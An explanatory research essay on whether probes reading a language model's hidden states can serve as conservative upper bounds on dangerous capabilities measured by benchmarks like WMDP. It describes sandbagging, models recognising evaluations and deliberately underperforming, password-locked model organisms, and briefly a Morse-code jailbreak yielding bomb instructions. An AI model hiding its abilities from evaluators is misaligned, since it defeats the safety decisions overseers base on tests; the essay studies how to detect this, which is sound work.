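# Probe readings as conservative upper bounds on dangerous AI capabilities

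## What are capability thresholds, and why look inside the model?

Developers of large language models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards or limits on release when a model reaches it. The tests mostly score what the model writes. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, provides a second measurement. On some questions, the probe identifies the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. The developer must then decide which of the two measurements to compare with the threshold.

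*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes dangerous-capability evaluations as a widely used trigger for safety plans that developers prepared in advance. For instance, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the document that reports a model's pre-release tests), Anthropic (2026) judged that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, because it did worse than the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

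Such a judgement can be wrong in either direction. If the tests underestimate a model, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, too little monitoring and no restriction on who can use it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this outcome for biology and offensive hacking. If the tests overestimate the model, they raise a false alarm, and the developer treats a model below the threshold as if it were above it. This causes delays and withholds service from legitimate users. The case for probes assumes that underestimating is the worse error.

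### From test questions to a threshold

A public test of dangerous knowledge must not teach that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a proxy, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which contains 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, and removed whatever reviewers flagged as sensitive. The removed items included 122 biosecurity questions, which were later used to check the proxy. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

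A harmless question in the same format is "Which enzyme copies RNA into DNA?", with the options (A) DNA ligase, (B) reverse transcriptase, (C) helicase and (D) amylase. The testing software gives the model the question and options, followed by "Answer:", and compares the scores the model assigns to the four letters as the next piece of text. The letter with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The behavioural score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and random guessing yields about 25%.

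Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 60% on a test of such questions, and a new model answers 45% of them correctly. Based on this behavioural score alone, the developer records the model as below the threshold and releases it with the ordinary safeguards. Real policies are more elaborate, but they also compare results with a level fixed beforehand. Some set that level below the dangerous one to leave a margin, like the Google DeepMind "alert thresholds" that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The 60% figure is chosen for easy arithmetic. A threshold for a current frontier model would need harder questions, because GPT-4 already scored above 80% on the biosecurity part of WMDP in 2024.

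Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, adds that measuring knowledge alone also overstates risk because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to supply them.

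The raw score is an imperfect measure even of knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, one point more than the invented model's 45%. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions, which leaves out those that three other models could guess from the options alone. We assume the invented test has been cleaned in the same way, so that its 45% reflects more than the length of the options.

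### Why the score is a floor

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, note that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that success on a task establishes a lower bound on capability, but failure doesn't rule out success with another prompt, better tools or further training. On multiple-choice questions, even this lower bound has to be adjusted for lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that could answer 27% of the questions and guessed the rest at random would score about 45%, because 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.25 ≈ 0.45.

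*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give such responses. A prompt that itself provides the ability doesn't count as reasonable. For a test of translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. The developer is worried about what the model possesses, and the behavioural score measures only what it exhibits under one set of conditions.

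Poor prompting and tooling account for some very large shortfalls. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. When another project gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Sometimes nobody thinks to try the prompt that matters. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release.

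Refusals also lower scores, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests. When Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so the evidence about ability had to come from the helpful-only version. The answer format can also lower scores. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, note that a model may write the correct answer in free text but choose a wrong option when the same question comes with four choices. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists practical obstacles, including CAPTCHAs, infrastructure failures and the expense of running a frontier model at its best hundreds of times.

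All of these shortfalls can occur in a model that isn't trying to hide anything. A model that sandbags, by contrast, deliberately scores below its real ability in an evaluation. Greenblatt and colleagues consider two ways this might happen. A company might train its model to hide abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a model with its own aims might recognise the test and hold back. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour in response. Taylor and colleagues add that developers could cause similar behaviour by mistake, for example through shallow unlearning that suppresses knowledge without removing it.

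Evaluators can look for signs of this in what the model writes. Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This method works only if the concealment shows in the text, and it may not. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves, within a formal model of testing, that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. A safety argument based only on behaviour must therefore assume that the model is not hiding its capabilities.

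When a model's score may be too low, evaluators usually try elicitation, which means prompting, training or otherwise adjusting the model so that it performs as well as it can. In fine-tuning elicitation, the evaluator further trains the model on some questions from the task under test, with correct answers, and then measures its score on others.

To test whether any such method works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. They build a model organism, which is a model deliberately given an unwanted behaviour so that it can be studied. For sandbagging, the standard choice is a password-locked model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a set string. Greenblatt and colleagues make one by fine-tuning a capable model on a strong model's answers to prompts that contain the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts that don't. The researchers use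 the password to measure the model's real ability, then withhold it and measure how much of that ability an elicitation method recovers. Probes can be tested in the same way.

### What an answer probe reads

A probe takes its data from a stage before the model has produced any answer. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the vector there and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the existing vector:

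*h*(next layer) = *h*(this layer) + update

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position in the text is a hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Park and colleagues study, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model computes scores for the next token only after the last layer, using the vector at the final position. These include the scores for A, B, C and D that determine the behavioural score. A hidden state in a middle layer can carry information about the right answer that has little or no effect on those scores.

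An answer probe is a small, usually linear, classifier that predicts the correct answer to a question from a model's hidden state. Some papers call it a knowledge probe.

1. The researcher runs the model on every question and saves the hidden state at the last token before the answer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where the probes look for errors in reasoning instead of answers, the probe is likewise the only component that learns.
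2. Each saved vector receives a label from the answer key. The enzyme question gets the label B, whatever letter the model itself chose.
3. The researcher fits the classifier to part of this data. For each letter it has one weight for every number in the hidden state. It multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and picks the letter with the highest total. In symbols, the four totals are *z* = *Wh* + *b*, and training adjusts *W* and *b* so that the highest total falls on the correct letter as often as possible.
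4. The researcher runs the finished classifier on questions that played no part in the training. Its accuracy on these is the probe reading.

The last step is indispensable because a probe can usually memorize its training labels. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and four options, *W* contains 16,384 weights, enough to fit a few hundred training questions even if their labels are random. Only the probe's accuracy on the held-out questions shows whether it has learned a pattern that generalizes. Li and colleagues trained four-way probes on half of the WMDP biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and kept the other half for testing. Researchers also often fit a separate probe at every layer. If they then report whichever does best on the final test, luck alone will push the reading up, so they need a separate set of questions for choosing the layer.

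Park and colleagues use a linear classifier, even though a larger network could extract more. They restrict themselves to linearly accessible knowledge partly because it is simple to exploit, which makes it more striking when the model's answer does not reflect it. They also fit a second probe to the same hidden states, using the model's chosen letters as labels instead of the answer key. Comparing the two probes lets them look for where in the network the correct answer and the model's eventual answer diverge.

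An answer probe is easy to confuse with a deception probe, which is a classifier trained on hidden states to tell honest from dishonest behaviour. A deception probe may indicate that a model is withholding information, but it does not identify the correct answer, so it provides no accuracy figure to compare with a threshold.

Park and colleagues call the discrepancy between what a model's hidden states encode and what the model answers the knowledge-prediction gap. They measure it in several ways. The simplest is to subtract the behavioural score from the probe reading on the same questions. Suppose the developer in the invented case has 1,000 questions, trains the probe on 500 and tests both the probe and the model on the other 500. The model answers 225 correctly (45%) and the probe gets 350 right (70%), so the gap is 25 percentage points. This figure can understate how often the two disagree,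 because the probe may also miss questions that the model gets right. Depending on the overlap, the probe is right and the model wrong on between 125 and 275 questions.

### The proposal

Let *B* be the behavioural score, *P* the probe reading and *T* the threshold. The ordinary rule counts the threshold as reached when *B* ≥ *T*. The proposal is to compare the higher of the two figures instead, so that the threshold counts as reached when

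max(*B*, *P*) ≥ *T*.

Under this rule, a probe reading can raise the estimate of a model's capability but not lower it. A reading below the behavioural score changes nothing, because the model has already shown in its answers that it can do better than the probe suggests. A developer therefore cannot use a low reading to argue that a model that has reached the threshold is below it. A reading above the behavioural score changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the two figures or equals the probe reading. With *B* at 45%, *P* at 70% and *T* at 60%, the decision changes. If *P* were 55%, it would still be ten points above *B*, but the decision would stay the same.

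So the developer must now apply the stricter safeguards to a model that gets fewer than half of the questions right. The model may hold the answers in a form that a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring out, or it may be sandbagging. In either case, the 45% understates its ability. Alternatively, the probe, which learned from an answer key, may have put together correct answers from information that the model can't use. In that case, the 70% is a false alarm if the model's real ability is below 60%. The proposal is conservative in the sense that it accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models. But nothing in the training procedure guarantees that 70% is an upper bound, meaning a figure that the model's true ability cannot exceed.

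## In what sense is a probe's accuracy an upper bound?

A probe reading can only be an upper bound on some definite quantity. The developer is worried about what people could get out of the model once it is released, so the natural choice is the best score that any allowed elicitation could produce. Let *E* be the set of allowed methods and *S*(*e*) the model's score on the test under method *e*. The capability to be bounded is then

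*C* = max *S*(*e*), taken over every *e* in *E*.

The behavioural score *B* comes from one of these methods, the bare question followed by "Answer:", so *B* ≤ *C*, apart from sampling error. The probe reading *P* is an upper bound if *P* ≥ *C*.

The contents of *E* depend on how the model is released. People who use a model through a company's website can rewrite their prompts and connect it to tools. People who download its weights can also fine-tune it, which makes *E* larger and may raise *C*. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accounts for this by defining a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields a numerical upper bound on how high particular models will score on some risk metric in a particular deployment. The developer picks the metric, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code per month. It then constructs a proxy task,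 elicits the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates to the metric. The essay considers only deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, since better scaffolding or training methods could later raise the model's true score.

A developer cannot test every malicious user, so in practice it sets an upper bound by hiring a red team to attack the model and arguing that the team is at least as capable as those users. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might use the model. A developer that relies on a probe replaces the contractors with a linear classifier and an answer key. It then has to argue that no allowed method gets more correct answers out of the model than this classifier does.

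### The case where a bound holds

For one narrow kind of elicitation, there is a proof that a probe's accuracy is an upper bound. At the last token before the answer, the model normalises (rescales) its final hidden state to get a vector *u*, then multiplies *u* by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) uses a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same two operations to hidden states from earlier layers to find which tokens already score highest there.

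On a four-choice question only four rows of the matrix matter. If *U* contains the rows for A, B, C and D, the model's scores for the letters are *z* = *Uu*, and its answer is the letter with the highest score. An answer probe on the same vector computes *z* = *Wu* + *b* and also picks the highest. With *W* = *U* and *b* = 0, the probe gives exactly the model's answers. The model's own way of choosing a letter is therefore one of the possible linear probes, and the best linear probe cannot do worse. If *L* is the accuracy of that best probe, then

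*L* = max accuracy(*W*, *b*) ≥ accuracy(*U*, 0) = *B*.

The inequality also covers any elicitation that leaves *u* unchanged and changes only how the model turns it into a letter. Suppose a model chooses A on 40% of questions, although A is correct on only 25%. Subtracting a constant from the score for A may correct some of its mistakes. This is another choice of *b*, so *L* is at least as high as the model's accuracy after the correction.

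The proof assumes that the model and the probe receive the same prompt, and that the probe uses the state from which the model produces its letter. A better prompt produces a different *u*, and the old value of *L* does not bound the model's score with the new prompt. The developer could fit a new probe for every prompt it tries, but this would cover only those prompts. The proof also does not cover elicitation by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the layers that compute *u*.

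The developer's probe may also be less accurate than the best possible one. Nobody knows the weights that achieve *L*, so the developer fits a probe to a limited number of questions. Its true accuracy is at most *L* but may be lower than *B*. Park and colleagues' probes mostly scored higher than the model, but one scored 0.6 points lower than Llama 3.1 8B on the social-science questions of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Another scored 0.3 points lower than Qwen 2.5 7B on PubMedQA, which asks about medical abstracts. Differences this small may be noise. The proposed rule ignores any reading below *B*, so they do no harm.

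So *B* cannot exceed *C* or *L*, and the fitted probe's true accuracy cannot exceed *L*. The proof does not establish that *C* is below *L*, let alone below *P*, and there are several known ways for *C* to be higher.

### Knowledge that a linear probe misses

A model can store a fact in a form that a linear probe can't find. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with small models that they trained from scratch. They generated a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. A model with 124 million parameters nearly memorized the texts and predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. After they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, it answered 9.7% of the questions about the other half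 correctly, and did best on the birth date, which always came right after the name. When they repeated the procedure with five biographies per person, varying the wording and sentence order, the model answered 96.6% correctly.

To explain the difference, they trained nearly linear probes on the last layer at several points in the text. In the model trained with one biography per person, the employer probe's accuracy stayed at about 2%, close to chance, until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to about 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences and not to the person. In the model trained with five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared.

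An evaluator who probed the first model on a person's name alone would conclude that it had not stored the person's employer. Fine-tuning would lead to the same conclusion, because accuracy after fine-tuning closely tracked the accuracy of a probe on the name. But the model would name the employer if prompted with the first four sentences of the biography. This prompt is a legitimate form of elicitation because it doesn't contain the answer, though only someone who already had most of the text could write it.

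The effect is probably weaker in models trained on the internet, where most subjects are described in many different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding varied biographies of another 100,000 people raised accuracy on people with a single biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. The effect may still matter for a hazardous fact that appears in only one document.

Even a fact that is linearly readable somewhere may not be readable where the evaluator looks. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B the DecisionDepth puzzles, which require following rules to pick one of several named candidates. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its answer. A small probe recovered the answer in 18.2% of cases, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model named it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 39.3% four tokens before, 85.7% one token before,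 and 38.9% two tokens after.

High readings in the middle of a text can also be misleading. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, Han and colleagues could predict that candidate with 96.6% accuracy, but the final answer with only 22.1%, where chance was 18.6%. At those positions the hidden state mostly carried the name the model was about to write. At layer 16 of 32 they could read neither the next name nor the final answer, and from layer 20 onwards they could read the next name more than 90% of the time. But with a different model, task and probe, they found the final answer easier to read than the next candidate.

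The design of the probe can matter just as much. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, while the models were still reasoning. Linear probes on the hidden state of a single token stayed near chance at every layer and position, but probes that learned to combine the states of many tokens succeeded. The probes were predicting the model's own final answer rather than the correct one, but the same problem applies when probe accuracy is used as a bound, because a reading near chance may be due to the probe.

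### Answers that exist only after written reasoning

The proof concerned a letter that the model gives immediately after the question, but current models usually write out some reasoning first. A single pass through the network allows only a limited number of successive steps, because each layer can build only on the layers before it. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input, so the next pass can build on it. The answer may therefore be absent from the hidden states at the end of the question and still appear a few hundred tokens later.

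The DecisionDepth puzzles are an extreme example. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probe recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.0%. A developer who took the probe reading as an upper bound would have underestimated the model's accuracy by about 80 percentage points. Han and colleagues caution that a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. Even if the information was present, the bound would still have been wrong, because the developer would have relied on the failed probe's figure.

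Other comparisons of one model with and without written reasoning show smaller gains. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on short factual questions with reasoning on and off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B in both modes on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model still wrote about 1,500 tokens per question in its "no-think" mode, so it might well have scored lower than the 42.8% in the table if it had answered immediately.

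| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DecisionDepth | 17.8% | 51.1% | Han and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Logical deduction | 58.0% | 85.0% | Han and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 42.8% | 53.1% | *Path-Lock Expert* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 27.9% | Gekhman and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 56.9% | Gekhman and colleagues |

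The last two rows are the most relevant to tests of hazardous knowledge, which mostly ask for facts. Reasoning helped even on questions with nothing to work out. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only a single fact, and accuracy still rose by seven points. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy reached 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Most of the gain in these single-answer scores therefore came from the additional computation. Recalling related facts also helped. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but the right one after it had listed the earlier kings.

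How much a one-pass reading misses depends on the questions. Boppana and colleagues could predict DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from early in its reasoning on MMLU, where most questions require recall. On GPQA-Diamond, their probe started near chance and improved only gradually as the model wrote. The effect of model strength is less clear. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sort astronomical observations into five classes, reasoning added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, and the strongest models gained most. But for factual recall, Gekhman and colleagues found larger relative gains in weaker models. A developer therefore can't correct every one-pass reading by adding the same fixed allowance.

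A model can also score higher than it does with ordinary reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that adding a short cue improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by a little over one point on two sets of trivia questions. Reinforcement learning then taught models to reason in ways that helped them recall more.

A developer can narrow the gap by letting the model compute more before taking the probe reading. Brauer and colleagues placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3 then solved 61% of small systems of equations, up from 31%, without writing out any reasoning. The inequality *L* ≥ *B* still holds with this prompt, but *B* is higher. Some newer models need less help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, can often give the answer in its first token when a question chains together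 four or five facts.

The developer can also let the model reason in full and probe the state just before it gives its answer letter. The reasoning then counts as part of the prompt, and the proof applies again. This works well for a model that is trying to answer correctly, but a sandbagging model might leave out the reasoning that leads to the answer, so the probe would have nothing to find.

An answer probe needs a fixed set of possible answers and a key that marks the right one. Many dangerous tasks, such as writing a working exploit or correcting a failed laboratory procedure, have neither. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which found scores from 58.6% to 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions across the models it compared, gives the same caution about multi-step tasks as Li and colleagues. Even with a perfect bound on the multiple-choice score, the developer would still have to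 take Redwood Research's last step and extrapolate from the proxy to the risk.

### What the answer key adds

A probe reading can also be far above anything the model could achieve. The reading is still an upper bound, just as 100% is an upper bound on every score, but such a loose bound produces false alarms. The usual cause is the answer key, from which the probe may have learned to combine information that the model never combines.

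For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. If the model's hidden state records which option is longest, a probe can learn this pattern from the answer key and get the same score without any knowledge of biology. Researchers have controls that can reveal when a probe's accuracy comes from a pattern it learned in training rather than from what the model knows.

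*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) formalizes how the result depends on the decoder. It starts with a set of intercepted messages in cipher. In Claude Shannon's information theory, these messages contain a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. But an observer with ordinary computing power can extract almost none of it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family *V* of predictors the observer can use, and call it *V*-information.

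In the present case, let *X* be the hidden state and *Y* the correct letter. Each predictor *f* in *V* takes a hidden state *x* and assigns a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) to each letter *y*. The remaining uncertainty about the letter is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve:

*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*).

The usable information is the amount by which seeing the hidden state reduces this penalty:

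*I*ᵥ(*X*→*Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*),

where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. With four equally common letters and logarithms to base 2, the first term is 2 bits. Suppose a probe always gives its favourite letter a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, and its favourite is correct 70% of the time. Its average penalty is about 1.36 bits, so the hidden state contains at least 0.64 bits of usable information for that family of probes.

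A larger family can lower *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) but never raise it, so a more complex probe may extract more information from the same hidden state. No single reading is therefore *the* amount of knowledge in the model. Processing data can never add Shannon information, but it can add *V*-information by making the data more usable, as deciphering a message does. The layers of a language model do something similar when they turn a representation that a linear probe can't decode into one that it can.

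This explains why the bound holds at the final state and not before. After a middle layer, the model applies many more nonlinear layers. Together these form a decoder outside the linear family, so they may extract an answer that no linear probe at that layer can find. After the final normalisation only a linear map remains, and that map belongs to the family. The definition also explains why readings can be too high. It uses whichever predictor in *V* best matches the correct answers, whether or not anything in the model works like that predictor.

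Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the likely error of a *V*-information estimate made from *N* examples. The limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. It is larger for richer families of predictors, so a developer who switches to a more powerful probe to miss less will need more examples to trust the result.

### Sampling error and guessing

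The 70% in the running example is an estimate too. Suppose the developer can spare only 200 questions for the final test, and the probe gets 140 of them right. The standard error and the one-sided 95% upper limit are

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032 and 0.70 + 1.645 × 0.032 ≈ 0.75.

If the probe's true accuracy were above 75%, it would score 140 or lower less than about 5% of the time. With the original example's 500 test questions, the limit would be about 73%. Real tests have similar margins. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, gives two-sided 95% intervals of about ±2 points for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and ±4 to 5 points for its 408 chemistry questions.

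The 75% is a limit on the accuracy of one fitted probe on more questions of the same kind. The best linear probe may do better, because more training questions might have led to better weights. Refitting the probe from a different random starting point can also change the result, which the formula doesn't account for. The 75% is even less a limit on the model's own accuracy, which may rise by far more than five points with written reasoning.

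The 70% includes lucky guesses, just as the model's 45% does. Turning the earlier calculation round gives the share *k* of questions on which the answer is available when the score is *p*:

*k* = (*p* − 0.25) / 0.75.

For a probe reading of 70%, *k* is 60%. This figure is not comparable with the developer's 60% threshold, which refers to the uncorrected score. After the same correction, the threshold becomes 47% and the model's own 45% becomes 27%. The correction keeps the three figures in the same order, so it cannot change the decision as long as the developer applies it to all of them.

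The formula assumes that a guess is right a quarter of the time. On a test where choosing the longest option scores 46%, guesses can be right more often. If that trick works equally well on the questions where the answer isn't otherwise available, a probe accuracy of 70% means the answer is available without the trick on only (0.70 − 0.46) / 0.54, or about 44%, of the questions.

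## How much more do probes find than an honest model says?

In the running example, the probe reading is 70% and the behavioural score is 45%, a gap of 25 percentage points. Whether that is alarming depends on how large the gap usually is in an honest model, meaning one that has no reason to hide anything. If honest models routinely showed gaps of 25 points, the proposed rule would put many of them over the threshold, and a large gap would be weak evidence of concealment. Researchers have measured gaps of zero to almost 30 points in small open models, depending mostly on the kind of question.

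### Multiple-choice tests

Park and colleagues compared probe readings with behavioural scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on eleven sets of multiple-choice questions. For each set they fitted the two probes described earlier, one trained on the answer key and the other on the letters the model chose.

They also took care not to understate the models' abilities. A model that favours one answer letter loses marks for reasons unrelated to what it knows, so they tried 32 prompt formats for each test and kept the one that spread the model's answers most evenly over the options. They showed each question with its options in several orders and chose the probe's layer using separate validation questions. Here are the gains on eight of the eleven tests, in percentage points.

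| Test | Subject | Llama 3.1 8B score | Probe gain | Qwen 2.5 7B score | Probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 56.7% | +19.6 | 58.8% | +21.3 |
| BBQ-Age | Stereotypes about age | 59.9% | +29.3 | 83.2% | +9.3 |
| BBH-Algorithmic | Logic puzzles | 45.1% | +5.5 | 51.0% | +4.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 32.6% | +4.1 | 47.8% | +2.5 |
| MMLU Humanities | Law, history, philosophy | 58.6% | +3.4 | 59.9% | +2.6 |
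| MMLU STEM | Science and computing | 54.7% | +0.2 | 65.2% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 85.0% | +0.2 | 90.9% | 0.0 |
| PubMedQA | Medical abstracts | 75.7% | 0.0 | 72.3% | −0.3 |

On the science tests, the probe and the model choose the same option on 98% of ARC-Challenge questions and about 90% of MMLU STEM questions. When they disagree on MMLU STEM, the probe is right about as often as the model, so the probe can be right and the model wrong on at most about 5% of all MMLU STEM questions.

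On TruthfulQA they agree only 62% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that the models' tendency to give definite answers, even when they should abstain, overrides their internal knowledge. In BBQ, for example, about half of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct option for those is "undetermined". On the two BBQ tests, Llama chose this option in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the probes chose it in 38% to 51%.

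But the probe's training labels could also explain these gains. "Undetermined" is correct about half the time, and a probe that learned only this from the labels could beat the model without being any better at telling which questions are undetermined. On TruthfulQA, a probe could similarly learn from the labels to mark down the answer that sounds most familiar. These two tests have the largest gaps, and on both the probe may have gained information from the labels that the model lacked.

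On the reasoning tests, the probe adds 2.5 to 5.5 points, a small part of what the models can do. Qwen scores 47.8% on the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and the probe scores 50.3%. When Park and colleagues let Qwen answer in free text, where it can write out its working, it got 91.6% of GSM8K problems right.

The gap also varies between models. On TruthfulQA, it is 28.8 points for Mistral 7B, 22.2 for Qwen3 4B and 14.2 for Qwen3 14B. The gap may shrink as models get larger, but two Qwen3 models are too few to establish a trend.

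### Can the model use what the probe reads?

If the model can use the information that the probe reads, the gap is ability that someone might bring out. Park and colleagues tested whether the model can use it with KAPPA, an intervention that changes the hidden state while the model is answering.

Call the answer probe's totals for the options *z*ₐ and those of the probe that predicts the model's choice *z*ₘ. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the hidden state *h* that gives the second probe the totals of the first:

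*h*′ = *h* + *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹(*z*ₐ − *z*ₘ),

where *W* contains the weights of the probe that predicts the model's choice. Multiplying both sides by *W* shows that this works, because the correction adds exactly *z*ₐ − *z*ₘ to the old totals. Suppose the answer probe favours B on the enzyme question while the model is heading for A. KAPPA moves the hidden state until the second probe also predicts B, and the remaining layers then run on the altered state. In the experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the target totals by 10 or 30 to strengthen the push, and applied it at one, three or six consecutive layers.

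With six layers, KAPPA raised Llama's score on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen 2.5 rose from 58.8% to 64.1%, about a quarter of the way to its probe's 80.1%. Qwen3 14B rose from 71.6% to 77.7%, less than half of the way to its probe's 85.8%. The gap between a model's original score and its probe's score therefore overstates what this intervention can recover, by a little for Llama and by a lot for the two Qwen models.

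Even the Llama result doesn't show that the model had the answers. KAPPA uses the answer probe on every question. If the probe has learned a shortcut from the answer key, KAPPA passes the shortcut's result to the model, and the model's score rises for the same reason as the probe's.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) shows how readily models respond to such a push. For each answer a model gave, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the hidden states of all the questions that received that answer. He then moved the hidden states of wrongly answered questions towards the average for the right answer. Late in the network, this corrected 83% to 97% of the mistakes, depending on the model. But when he moved the states towards a randomly chosen third answer, the models gave that answer in 82% to 95% of cases, so a model that gives the right answer after a push may simply be following the push.

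Park and colleagues also tested KAPPA in a harder setting, where the model sees no answer options. When they applied the TruthfulQA probes to Qwen 2.5 as it answered in free text, its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. This is some evidence that the model can use the knowledge for more than choosing a letter, but the 2.5-point gain is far smaller than the 21.3-point gap in multiple choice. The same procedure slightly lowered the GSM8K score, from 91.6% to 90.7%.

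Probes trained on one test also mostly failed to help on another. The successful transfers were between tests that need similar skills, such as from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age. If the probes had found a general signal for the option that the model takes to be correct, they would probably have transferred more widely.

### Facts that the model fails to produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied questions where the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it from a list. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. If the reference answer wasn't among the samples, which happened for 64% of questions, they added it.

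They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and scoring method,

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

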